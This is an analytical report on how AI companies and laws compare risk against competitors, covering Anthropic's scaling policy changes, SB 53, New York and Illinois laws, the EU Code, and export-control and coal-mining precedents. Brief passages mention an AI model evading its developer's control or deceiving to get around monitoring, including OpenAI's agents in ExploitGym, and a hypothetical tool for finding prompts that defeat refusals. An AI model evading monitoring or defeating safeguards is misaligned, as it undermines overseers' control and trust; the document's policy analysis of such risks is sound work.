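To use such a clause, a company has to know how capable the other model is and how good its safeguards are. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably find out either. Published test results may exaggerate a model's ability, or come from tests that others can't compare with their own. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always detect the rest by watching how a model behaves. A company under commercial pressure may also be too quick to believe its own protections are good and its rival's are poor.

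AI companies have trouble assessing even their own models and safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet established whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that these hadn't run on a large set of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious finding in the company's report. Anthropic overlooked this gap in its own filters for eleven months, so it can hardly be confident about OpenAI's filters.

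Independent evaluators could make these comparisons more reliable. METR now works inside Anthropic with "employee-like access", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), and OpenAI has also chosen METR as one of its embedded assessors. An organisation that sees both companies' safeguards could say which are weaker, if both companies let it publish its findings.

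### How Anthropic gave up its fixed standard

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy made one narrow exception based on competitors' behavior. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

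In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a much broader exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and try to persuade the US government to regulate. The new exception no longer depended on the other developer being a bad actor, and it dropped the 2023 plan to consult the government first.

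The claim that the increase would be small is plausible for redundant harms but much less plausible for accidents. The 2024 exception didn't distinguish between the two.

With Version 3, in February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It now publishes one list of what it plans to do whatever happens and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the measures on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

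The two lists differ widely for the most dangerous models, those that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work, search them for threats, test its models' alignment systematically and fund ambitious research on security. Under the list for the industry, a company would need a strong argument that nobody could use the models to cause a catastrophe, not even its own chief executive or a government that stole the weights. Anthropic could carry out its whole plan and still not be able to make that argument.

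### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic says it compares itself with competitors because of a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all acted, but anyone who acts alone loses. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

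This can be a good argument if the safety research reduces total risk by more than withdrawing would. But Anthropic has to estimate that benefit itself, and it has an interest in a high estimate. The argument is also stronger against stopping for good than against a delay of a few months, which wouldn't end anyone's safety research. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

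In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a larger claim of the same kind. He says that a company run as Anthropic intended could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist, so its marginal risk would be negative. His evidence is mostly about influence on other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

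It is hard to know which effect is larger, since nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. But if Amodei is right that Anthropic influences its competitors, the case for version 3 is weaker, because Anthropic should expect them to adopt its weaker promises as well as its good practices.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop policies of this kind, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had never thought the commitments needed to be ironclad. He hoped that safeguards companies widely practised or supported would shape the law. Governments keen to regulate would treat companies' voluntary practices as the minimum, and if governments weren't keen, those practices might be the best anyone could get. On this view, Anthropic's actual safeguards matter more than its promise to pause.

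A strict promise can also give a company bad incentives. If admitting that a model is dangerous means having to stop, the company has a reason to decide that the model isn't dangerous, or to soften the requirement. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for those protections so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. That may well be true, but it was an awkward time to reconsider the rule. Version 3 makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, because the company doesn't then have to stop.

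People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. One participant in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, an earlier discussion on LessWrong, argued that the original policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. A reader replied to Karnofsky's post that a promise to delay "if needed" would be strange if it silently meant "unless others aren't delaying". Many people had evidently understood Anthropic's promise to mean that it would stop even if others did not.

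### The least careful company sets the standard

Williams and colleagues wrote before version 3, but their main objection also applies to it. When companies measure risk against their competitors, the least responsible company effectively sets the baseline for the rest. One irresponsible company could lead several others to lower their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

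They also question whether careful companies are at a disadvantage. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, help a company prepare for future regulation, and protect it if something goes wrong. Amodei makes a similar point about recruitment. These benefits don't prove that safety pays for itself, since some safeguards are slow and expensive, but a company shouldn't assume that being more careful than its rivals means losing to them.

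Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a different criticism. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he writes that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic looks very good if the problems of AI safety are hard but within reach of its methods, but that if they are much harder, being better than its competitors won't save anyone. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can't show how hard the problems are.

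### What Anthropic has to disclose instead

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the fixed standard. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, requires each report to assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the total.

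It has further duties if it concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high and defends going ahead partly on the ground that its own share is small. The report must then cover:

- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits there are in going ahead
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

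Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report needs explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its directors.

These rules are a clear improvement on the 2024 exception. A company that argues its competitors are just as dangerous must say publicly how dangerous they all are, and people other than its chief executive have to agree. But the policy doesn't name any level of total risk at which the board and the Trust must refuse. Anthropic also decides for itself whether marginal risk played a major role.

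The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic is one of the few companies at the front of the field, and some of its competitors' risk exists because they are trying to keep up with it, so that part doesn't count as unavoidable from Anthropic's point of view.

### The Risk Reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. It assesses four threats: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. Two of the ratings rose, though neither went above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security findings. The misalignment rating went from "very low" to "low", and the gap in the filters led Anthropic to revise its rating for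 known weapons. Automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of this rating because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the report covered an unreleased model that Anthropic had no plans to offer to outsiders.

These are all ratings of absolute risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes that the report also assesses marginal risk, given everyone else's models. But the case on misalignment doesn't seem to depend on the marginal assessment. Its core argument consists of eight claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that unknown, severe misalignment is very unlikely, and none of them compares Anthropic with a competitor. As long as Anthropic can rate its own risk as low, it has little need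 to argue that others are just as dangerous, so the rules for such arguments haven't yet been seriously tested.

Whether the ratings are accurate is a separate question. METR has reviewed the parts of both 2026 reports that deal with automated research. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February report, METR's staff saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

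METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold, which requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold. Since they couldn't be certain about a single company even with inside access, a competitor would have very little chance of making the same judgment from public documents.

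### The threshold and the pause of November 2026

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company's filing, which based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic act on acceleration that it expects but hasn't yet observed. Outsiders can't check this expectation because Anthropic has kept its forecasts for future models confidential.

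The *Financial Times* reported on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That part is almost certainly the plan for automated research, which includes logs, alignment tests and security projects. If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and Anthropic withholds important information from the public version, an external reviewer must also examine the full report.

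Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out when it must delay:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it must delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All relevant competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

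If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay.

However high the total risk is, these commitments don't require Anthropic to delay in the situation that people worry about most, a close race in which some competitors are careless or nobody can tell whether they are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. In November, it would have struggled to show that it was clearly ahead, because OpenAI and Google were also building very capable models. After what happened at OpenAI that summer, there was also no strong evidence that every competitor was careful.

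On November 30, Amodei announced several delays anyway. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and restricted its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop describes the six-week delay as applying to a release, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, agrees with Nolan that it applies to training, and adds that no specific incident prompted it.

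The pause therefore fits best under a sentence outside the list of commitments, in which Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. Anthropic had clarified this point in April. Amodei also gave an absolute reason for holding back releases. He said the classifiers were not yet at "the standard that we believe more capable models require", and he didn't say they were worse than a competitor's.

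Anthropic did more in November than its commitments seem to have required. That supports Karnofsky's view that practice can matter more than promises. But a voluntary pause gives outsiders little to rely on, because Anthropic chose the standard, will judge its own compliance, and can end the pause if a competitor pulls ahead.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the six-week delay, Nolan reports. This is some evidence that a company can slow down alone without suffering for it, but it is weak evidence because the delay was short and the rise reflects only one morning's trading.

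Amodei still regards a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise depends on absolute risk, not on what competitors do, though he gave no numerical threshold and no procedure for deciding. For now, the gap between what Anthropic recommends to everyone and what it will do alone is clearest in another of his proposals. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days.

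## Which baselines do AI laws and official guidance set?

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish one and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. None of these four texts specifies a total level of AI risk that is too high, but they contain several comparisons, which use different baselines.

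### California's exclusion for public information

California's law, usually called SB 53, is about "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. In the incident, the model must do at least one of three things:

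- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that a model provides if the public can already find it "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are broadly trained, general-purpose models, including the ones behind today's chatbots. The exclusion is a test of marginal risk, so a model doesn't create a catastrophic risk in the legal sense by repeating what a library book already explains.

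The last five words of the exclusion determine the baseline. The exclusion doesn't apply if a competitor's model gives the same explanation but no book or website does. The baseline is therefore close to what Chen and Alaga call a pre-AI baseline.

Legislators added the exclusion by amendment. A September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly summarises it as covering information in substantially the same form as "a publicly available source", without mentioning foundation models. If the law had used that wording, a developer could have argued that an open-weight model was a publicly available source, and the baseline would have risen with every such release.

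Even the enacted wording doesn't fix the baseline at one point in time, as Anthropic did when it chose the AI models of 2023. If someone asks a model a dangerous question and posts the answer on a website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, although the information came from one. As people publish more text written by AI, the baseline could rise without any human expert revealing anything new. A court might reject this reading, but the wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

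The exclusion also doesn't take into account how many people would have found the information. In the earlier example of two equally capable tools, the second nearly doubled the number of successful attacks because it was better known. The words "substantially similar form" may narrow the exclusion, since a clear set of instructions is hardly similar to forty papers that each contain one piece of it. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't help the developer of a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself.

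If two models could each help a terrorist carry out the same attack, both might fall below Meta's critical threshold, but it seems that both could "materially contribute" to the attack under California's definition. California's definition handles overdetermined harms better, although it doesn't specify how large a contribution has to be.

### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are absolute, but they concern only severity. SB 53 sets no limit on how probable a catastrophe may be, and it applies the figures to each incident separately. If a model helped with 100 separate attacks that each killed ten people, it would contribute to 1,000 deaths, but no single attack would be large enough to count.

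SB 53 also doesn't forbid a developer from releasing a model above some level of risk. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million have to define their own thresholds, describe their safeguards, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A company could presumably include in its framework a clause like OpenAI's, which allows weaker safeguards if a competitor's are weaker still. Using the clause would then comply with the framework. If the company added the clause later, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

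The law does limit what a company can say about such a decision. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer might break this rule by calling its model's catastrophic risk negligible only because a competitor's model was equally dangerous, since the legal definition doesn't subtract the competitor's risk. The company could more safely say that the risk was high but that withholding its own model would barely reduce it.

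Nobody has to add up the risk from all developers. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised information about serious incidents each year. This may show whether harm is increasing, but it won't include an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Another department has to recommend each year whether to change which models and developers the law covers. That review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the baseline could go unexamined for a long time.

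### New York and Illinois use the same definition

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment replaced New York's definition of serious harm with California's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now contains California's exclusion for public information word for word.

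The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does the same. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three states therefore exclude other companies' models from the baseline for public information, but let developers choose the baselines in their own frameworks.

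The laws differ more in how they check those frameworks. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million after that. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must describe the developer's internal controls and assess whether it complied with the law, but does not have to assess whether the risk was acceptable. If a framework used a competitor's model as its baseline, the auditor could confirm that the developer had applied that baseline correctly without evaluating the choice.

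### The European Code's mixture of standards

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further, because companies that sign it can release a model only after judging all of its systemic risks acceptable. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but have to set the criteria in advance.

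This is the closest to an absolute standard in the four texts. A company can't excuse a risk just by showing that it has grown little since the last release, unless its criteria allow that. But the standard applies to each model separately. If five companies each accept a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9% a year. Each company also defines the standard for itself, and might try to define it in relative terms, such as "no more dangerous than the best open model".

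The Code explicitly uses relative standards elsewhere. Signatories must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a model. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can skip this if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that signatories don't have to publish summaries of their safety documents for "similarly safe or safer" models.

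This saves effort when a developer makes a small change to a model that outsiders have already examined. It is much like 510(k) clearance for medical devices, but with a better starting point, since the older model must already have met the Code's requirements. But similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, and a series of models that are each comparable to the last can still drift from the first. Regulators could prevent most of this drift by requiring that each reference model has had its own full evaluation.

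The Code's security rule uses a baseline that moves even more easily. Signatories must protect their models from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is sensible and resembles Google DeepMind's. But published weights can't be recalled, so each stronger open model can only add to the list of exempt models. For example, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it may have removed the reason to protect some weaker private models.

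It can also be hard to judge whether a model is "less capable". A private model could be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at biology, and an attacker could use the two together. The exemption is safest when the open model is at least as good as the private one at every dangerous task.

The remaining uncertainty is about competitors' models and misuse. In an October 2025 brief, Williams and colleagues concluded that the EU's rules seem to allow comparisons with open models for security, but leave it unclear whether a company can use competitors as the baseline when it decides on other safeguards. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the brief, was a vice-chair of the expert group that drafted the Code's safety chapter, so the ambiguity probably isn't due to a careless reading.

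The Code arguably forbids companies from justifying a model's risks by comparing it with a competitor's more dangerous model. The Code's test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and a competitor's carelessness doesn't reduce those risks. The rule on similarly safe models also requires a reference model that complies with the Code, which would make little sense if companies could use any dangerous model for comparison. On the other hand, companies write their own acceptance criteria, and the security rule shows that the drafters were willing to use other developers' models as a baseline. The case against allowing such comparisons seems stronger, but a company could rely on them until a regulator objected.

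| Rule | What the developer compares | Type of standard |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: more than 50 people or $1 billion | Possible harm with a fixed amount | Absolute, for severity only |
| State laws: public information | The model's output with sources other than foundation models | Relative, close to pre-AI |
| EU Code: risk acceptance | The model's risks with criteria set in advance | Absolute, unless the company's criteria are relative |
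| EU Code: "similarly safe" models | The new model with one that already complies | Relative, post-AI |
| EU Code: security exemption | The model with open-weight models | Relative, post-AI |

### Federal and international guidance

US federal officials used marginal risk as a standard before any of these rules existed. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, judged open weights by the risks and benefits they add compared with closed models and existing technology. The agency didn't recommend restricting open weights at the time, and advised the government to keep monitoring the evidence.

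The federal report's baseline includes other AI models, unlike California's. The difference is reasonable because the report examined what publishing a model's weights adds to offering a similar model through a company's servers, while California's legislators wanted to identify models that could contribute to a catastrophe at all. A developer that used the federal baseline to judge whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe would leave out most of the risk that AI has added.

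The International AI Safety Report, which experts write to inform governments, also discussed marginal risk in its 2025 edition, but it doesn't bind anyone. The US government hasn't settled the matter since. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, describes federal policymakers as still working through questions like those SB 53 addresses, and suggests that California's experience could help them.

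### An evaluation tool that also helps attackers

Suppose a non-profit publishes a free program for finding prompts that get past a model's refusals. Developers use it to test their safeguards, but attackers also use it to defeat those safeguards. SB 53 doesn't apply to the non-profit, because the program isn't a frontier model and the non-profit hasn't trained one.

The answer would probably be the same if the non-profit published a modified open model with its refusals removed. California counts the computing used in the original training to decide whether a modified model is a frontier model, but its definition of a frontier developer seems to require that the person used that much computing themselves. A small team that adds a few hours of training to someone else's model would not have used that much.

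The EU Code doesn't apply to the non-profit either, because it is for companies whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. The European Commission says that the safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers, and the Code's drafters assumed about 5 to 15. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 applies to about five to eight companies. Most independent safety researchers are therefore free to choose their own baseline, or not to assess the risk at all. New York's law exempts universities doing academic research on AI models, even if they train a very large one.

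The result would be only slightly different if one of the large developers published the tool. SB 53 would apply to the company, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, not publishing a separate program. The company would have to consider the tool mainly when assessing its own models, since the tool makes their safeguards easier to defeat, and so would every other large developer whose models it worked on. The laws therefore require the companies whose models the tool attacks, rather than its publisher, to account for the added risk.

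A developer that runs the tool to test its own frontier model, however, is using the model, so any catastrophic risk from the test counts. Large developers in all three states must regularly send officials summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use. But giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a release report first. Illinois extends this exemption to outsiders who are researching the model, which would more clearly cover interpretability work.

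The duty to report incidents is narrower than the duty to assess risk. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model if that causes death or injury. No injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so that exception might not have covered OpenAI's agents.

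If an attacker used the non-profit's tool to get help with a weapon from a company's model, the tool's involvement alone wouldn't exclude the harm from the definition. SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model didn't materially contribute. But the RAISE Act explicitly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person or factor was responsible, without specifying whether that argument should succeed.

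## How do courts and regulators test the claim that someone else would do it anyway?

A developer using the argument the RAISE Act leaves open would tell a court that the harm would have happened without its model. Exporters, mining companies and employers have made similar claims for decades. Officials and judges have had to decide who must prove such a claim, what evidence is enough, and what to do if they get it wrong.

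### Export controls and foreign suppliers

American companies need a licence to export certain products that have military uses. The requirement achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good product elsewhere. Since 1977, Congress has told the government not to control products when buyers can get equally good ones elsewhere, unless the president decides that national security requires it.

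The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, investigates claims of "foreign availability" under rules set out in BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. A claim has to meet four criteria:

- The country in question can actually get the product, because someone makes it there or another country will supply it.
- The product comes from a source outside the United States.
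- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For countries such as China and Russia, that means enough to meet their military needs.
- Its quality is comparable, including how it works, how well it performs, how easy it is to maintain, how long it lasts, and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.

These criteria are much stricter than asking whether an alternative exists. In the earlier example of two equally capable tools, only 40% of attackers could use the first. A developer who cited the first tool to show that the second was harmless would probably fail the quantity criterion.

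For exports to friendlier countries, a product ordinarily doesn't count as available if buyers need a licence from a government that cooperates with American controls. By the same reasoning, a competitor's model with strong safeguards wouldn't count as available to attackers.

The company making the claim has to supply credible evidence, such as sales receipts, shipping documents, samples, or eyewitness accounts of the product in use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion, and it collects more from industry, other departments and intelligence agencies. It then makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce or a deputy, whose decision the company can appeal.

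In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association for companies that supply chip makers, claimed that China already had access to a type of machine that etches patterns into chips. Manufacturers use them to make parts for radars and satellites, among other things. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2015), staff from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security visited a company in China that made such machines and a factory there that used one. In February 2015 the Commerce Department agreed with SEMI. That May, a rule in the Federal Register (2015) made the American machines eligible for an exception to the export licence requirement.

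This was a strong case because the alternative came from China itself, so no other government could have cut off the supply. SEMI's members stood to gain from the decision, but officials made it, and they could inspect the machines.

The rules are also designed to prevent a form of baseline drift. If BIS refuses a company a licence, the company can ask it to reconsider on the grounds of foreign availability. If the company wins, the licence covers only the products, countries and quantities in its claim. The Secretary won't approve a sale that would itself make the control ineffective. Under the rules, companies also shouldn't be able to defeat a control by supplying a country in instalments.

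Even if a claim succeeds, the president can keep the control for six months, and for up to twelve more if talks are making progress. During that time the government has to negotiate with the countries that supply the alternative to try to get them to stop. If they don't, BIS must lift the control. This seems a sensible way to treat an alternative that depends on other people's decisions. If an AI company wanted to relax its safeguards because of a careless competitor, a similar rule could require it to first spend some months trying to get the competitor to improve.

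Few claims succeeded in the procedure's early years. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 35 assessments that the Commerce Department had begun by July 1987. It had completed nine:

| Result | Assessments |
|---|---|
| Removed the control because of foreign availability | 2 |
| Decided that the existing rules didn't require a licence | 3 |
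| Rejected the claim of foreign availability | 4 |

The nine took 16 months on average, although the department's own standard was 90 days. The department made several more findings of foreign availability later that year. The Defense Department often disputed draft findings that favoured exporters but had never disputed one that went against them. GAO didn't judge whether the findings were correct, so its figures don't show how often the procedure gets the answer wrong.

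Requiring careful proof also discourages people from using the procedure. GAO reported in 1987 that few companies asked for these assessments. In *Foreign Availability Procedures* (2020), BIS expected only two claims a year, each taking the claimant and other outside contributors about 255 hours. A research team could hardly spend that long on every small tool it releases, so a procedure like this would suit only the most dangerous releases.

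If the facts change, BIS can review a finding and the Secretary can restore the control, but that won't bring back machines companies have already exported.

### Would other coal take its place?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions and compare each proposal with its alternatives, including doing nothing. In 2010 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land to mining companies, completed a study of proposed coal leases in Wyoming. Four of the leases, later challenged in court, would extend the lives of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal.

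Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. BLM nevertheless concluded that refusing the leases would make no real difference to emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

Judge Briscoe (2017) rejected this conclusion for a federal appeals court in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*. BLM had given no figures for how much other coal there was, how fast companies could mine it, or how much more it would cost. It had said that the replacement coal would be more expensive, but assumed that power companies would burn just as much. A government forecast that BLM relied on contradicted this assumption. In one of its scenarios, coal cost 52% more in 2030 than in the main forecast, and the country burned 16% less.

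The court called BLM's assumption "perfect substitution" and found it unsupported, and also irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. But the court didn't rule out partial substitution. BLM might have been able to defend a claim that other mines would replace 90% of the coal, for instance. The leases would then have added a tenth of the 382 million tons, or about 38 million tons a year, if the replacement coal was equally polluting and nothing else replaced the rest. Rounding 90% up to 100% would have left out this very large amount.

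The environmental groups that sued had to meet a standard that strongly favours agencies, and they had given BLM no evidence against its assumption. They won because BLM had no evidence for it either. But the court only ordered BLM to revise its study. It left the leases in place, and companies were already mining under three of them. NEPA also allows an agency to choose the more harmful option if it discloses the harm and gives rational reasons. An agency that makes a bad assumption may therefore only have to write a better study after the mining has begun.

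In Australia, the New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) considered a similar argument from Gloucester Resources, which wanted to open a mine at Rocky Hill to produce coal for making steel. The barrister Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, explains that the court had to decide for itself whether to allow the mine, which it seldom does. In most leading climate cases, judges only review whether somebody else's decision was lawful.

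The company's expert argued that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, and that emissions might rise because some of those countries had weaker environmental rules. This argument resembles the claim that a careful AI company should keep developing AI because less careful ones would take its place.

The court rejected the argument because the company hadn't shown that other mines would replace its own. It had no evidence about how prices and supply would respond to a refusal. India and Indonesia might also refuse new mines, especially if a rich country such as Australia did so first. What other countries did could therefore depend on Australia's decision, just as one laboratory's choice to publish can affect another's.

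The court also thought the argument's logic was flawed. If a mine's environmental impact is unacceptable, the court said, it "remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused," even if another mine might have the same impact.

This is persuasive when the other mine is hypothetical, as it was here. It would be less persuasive if another mine were certain to open and do the same damage, because refusing the first mine would then protect its neighbours without helping the climate.

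The court's findings are also in some tension. It found that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand for this kind of coal, so nobody would need to open a new mine abroad. But if those mines produced more because Rocky Hill never opened, their extra coal would replace some of Rocky Hill's. The court held that refusing the mine would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions, but it doesn't seem to have subtracted emissions from any such extra coal.

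A climate scientist, Will Steffen, told the court that existing and approved mines would already use up the world's emissions budget, so it should allow no new ones. The court found this argument logical but objected that it gave priority to whoever had come first. It preferred to compare mines with similar emissions and refuse the ones that would do more damage in other ways. A regulator could divide a risk budget between AI developers on the same principle, favouring the most beneficial releases over the earliest ones.

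Rocky Hill did badly in that comparison. The court said the mine's effects on planning, the landscape and local people were enough to refuse it, and that its emissions were a further reason. So the company would have lost even if it had proved that other coal would replace its own. *Does latest NSW Land and Environment Court decision dampen interest* (Thomas, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reported that another challenge to a coal project in the state had failed by the end of March. It also noted that best practice in assessing emissions can differ from what the law requires.

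### When an agency can leave the question out

In May 2025 the US Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to avoid these questions. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, and an appeals court had faulted the board for limiting its study of the environmental effects. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the dispute was about whether the board had to consider the extra oil drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway might encourage.

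The Supreme Court disagreed with the appeals court by eight votes to none. It held that NEPA doesn't require an agency to consider the effects of projects separate in time and place from the one it is approving (ELR, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). Judges must also defer to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of its study if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness" (Linklaters, *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*). Even if a study is inadequate, the approval can sometimes stand while the agency corrects the study (Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*).

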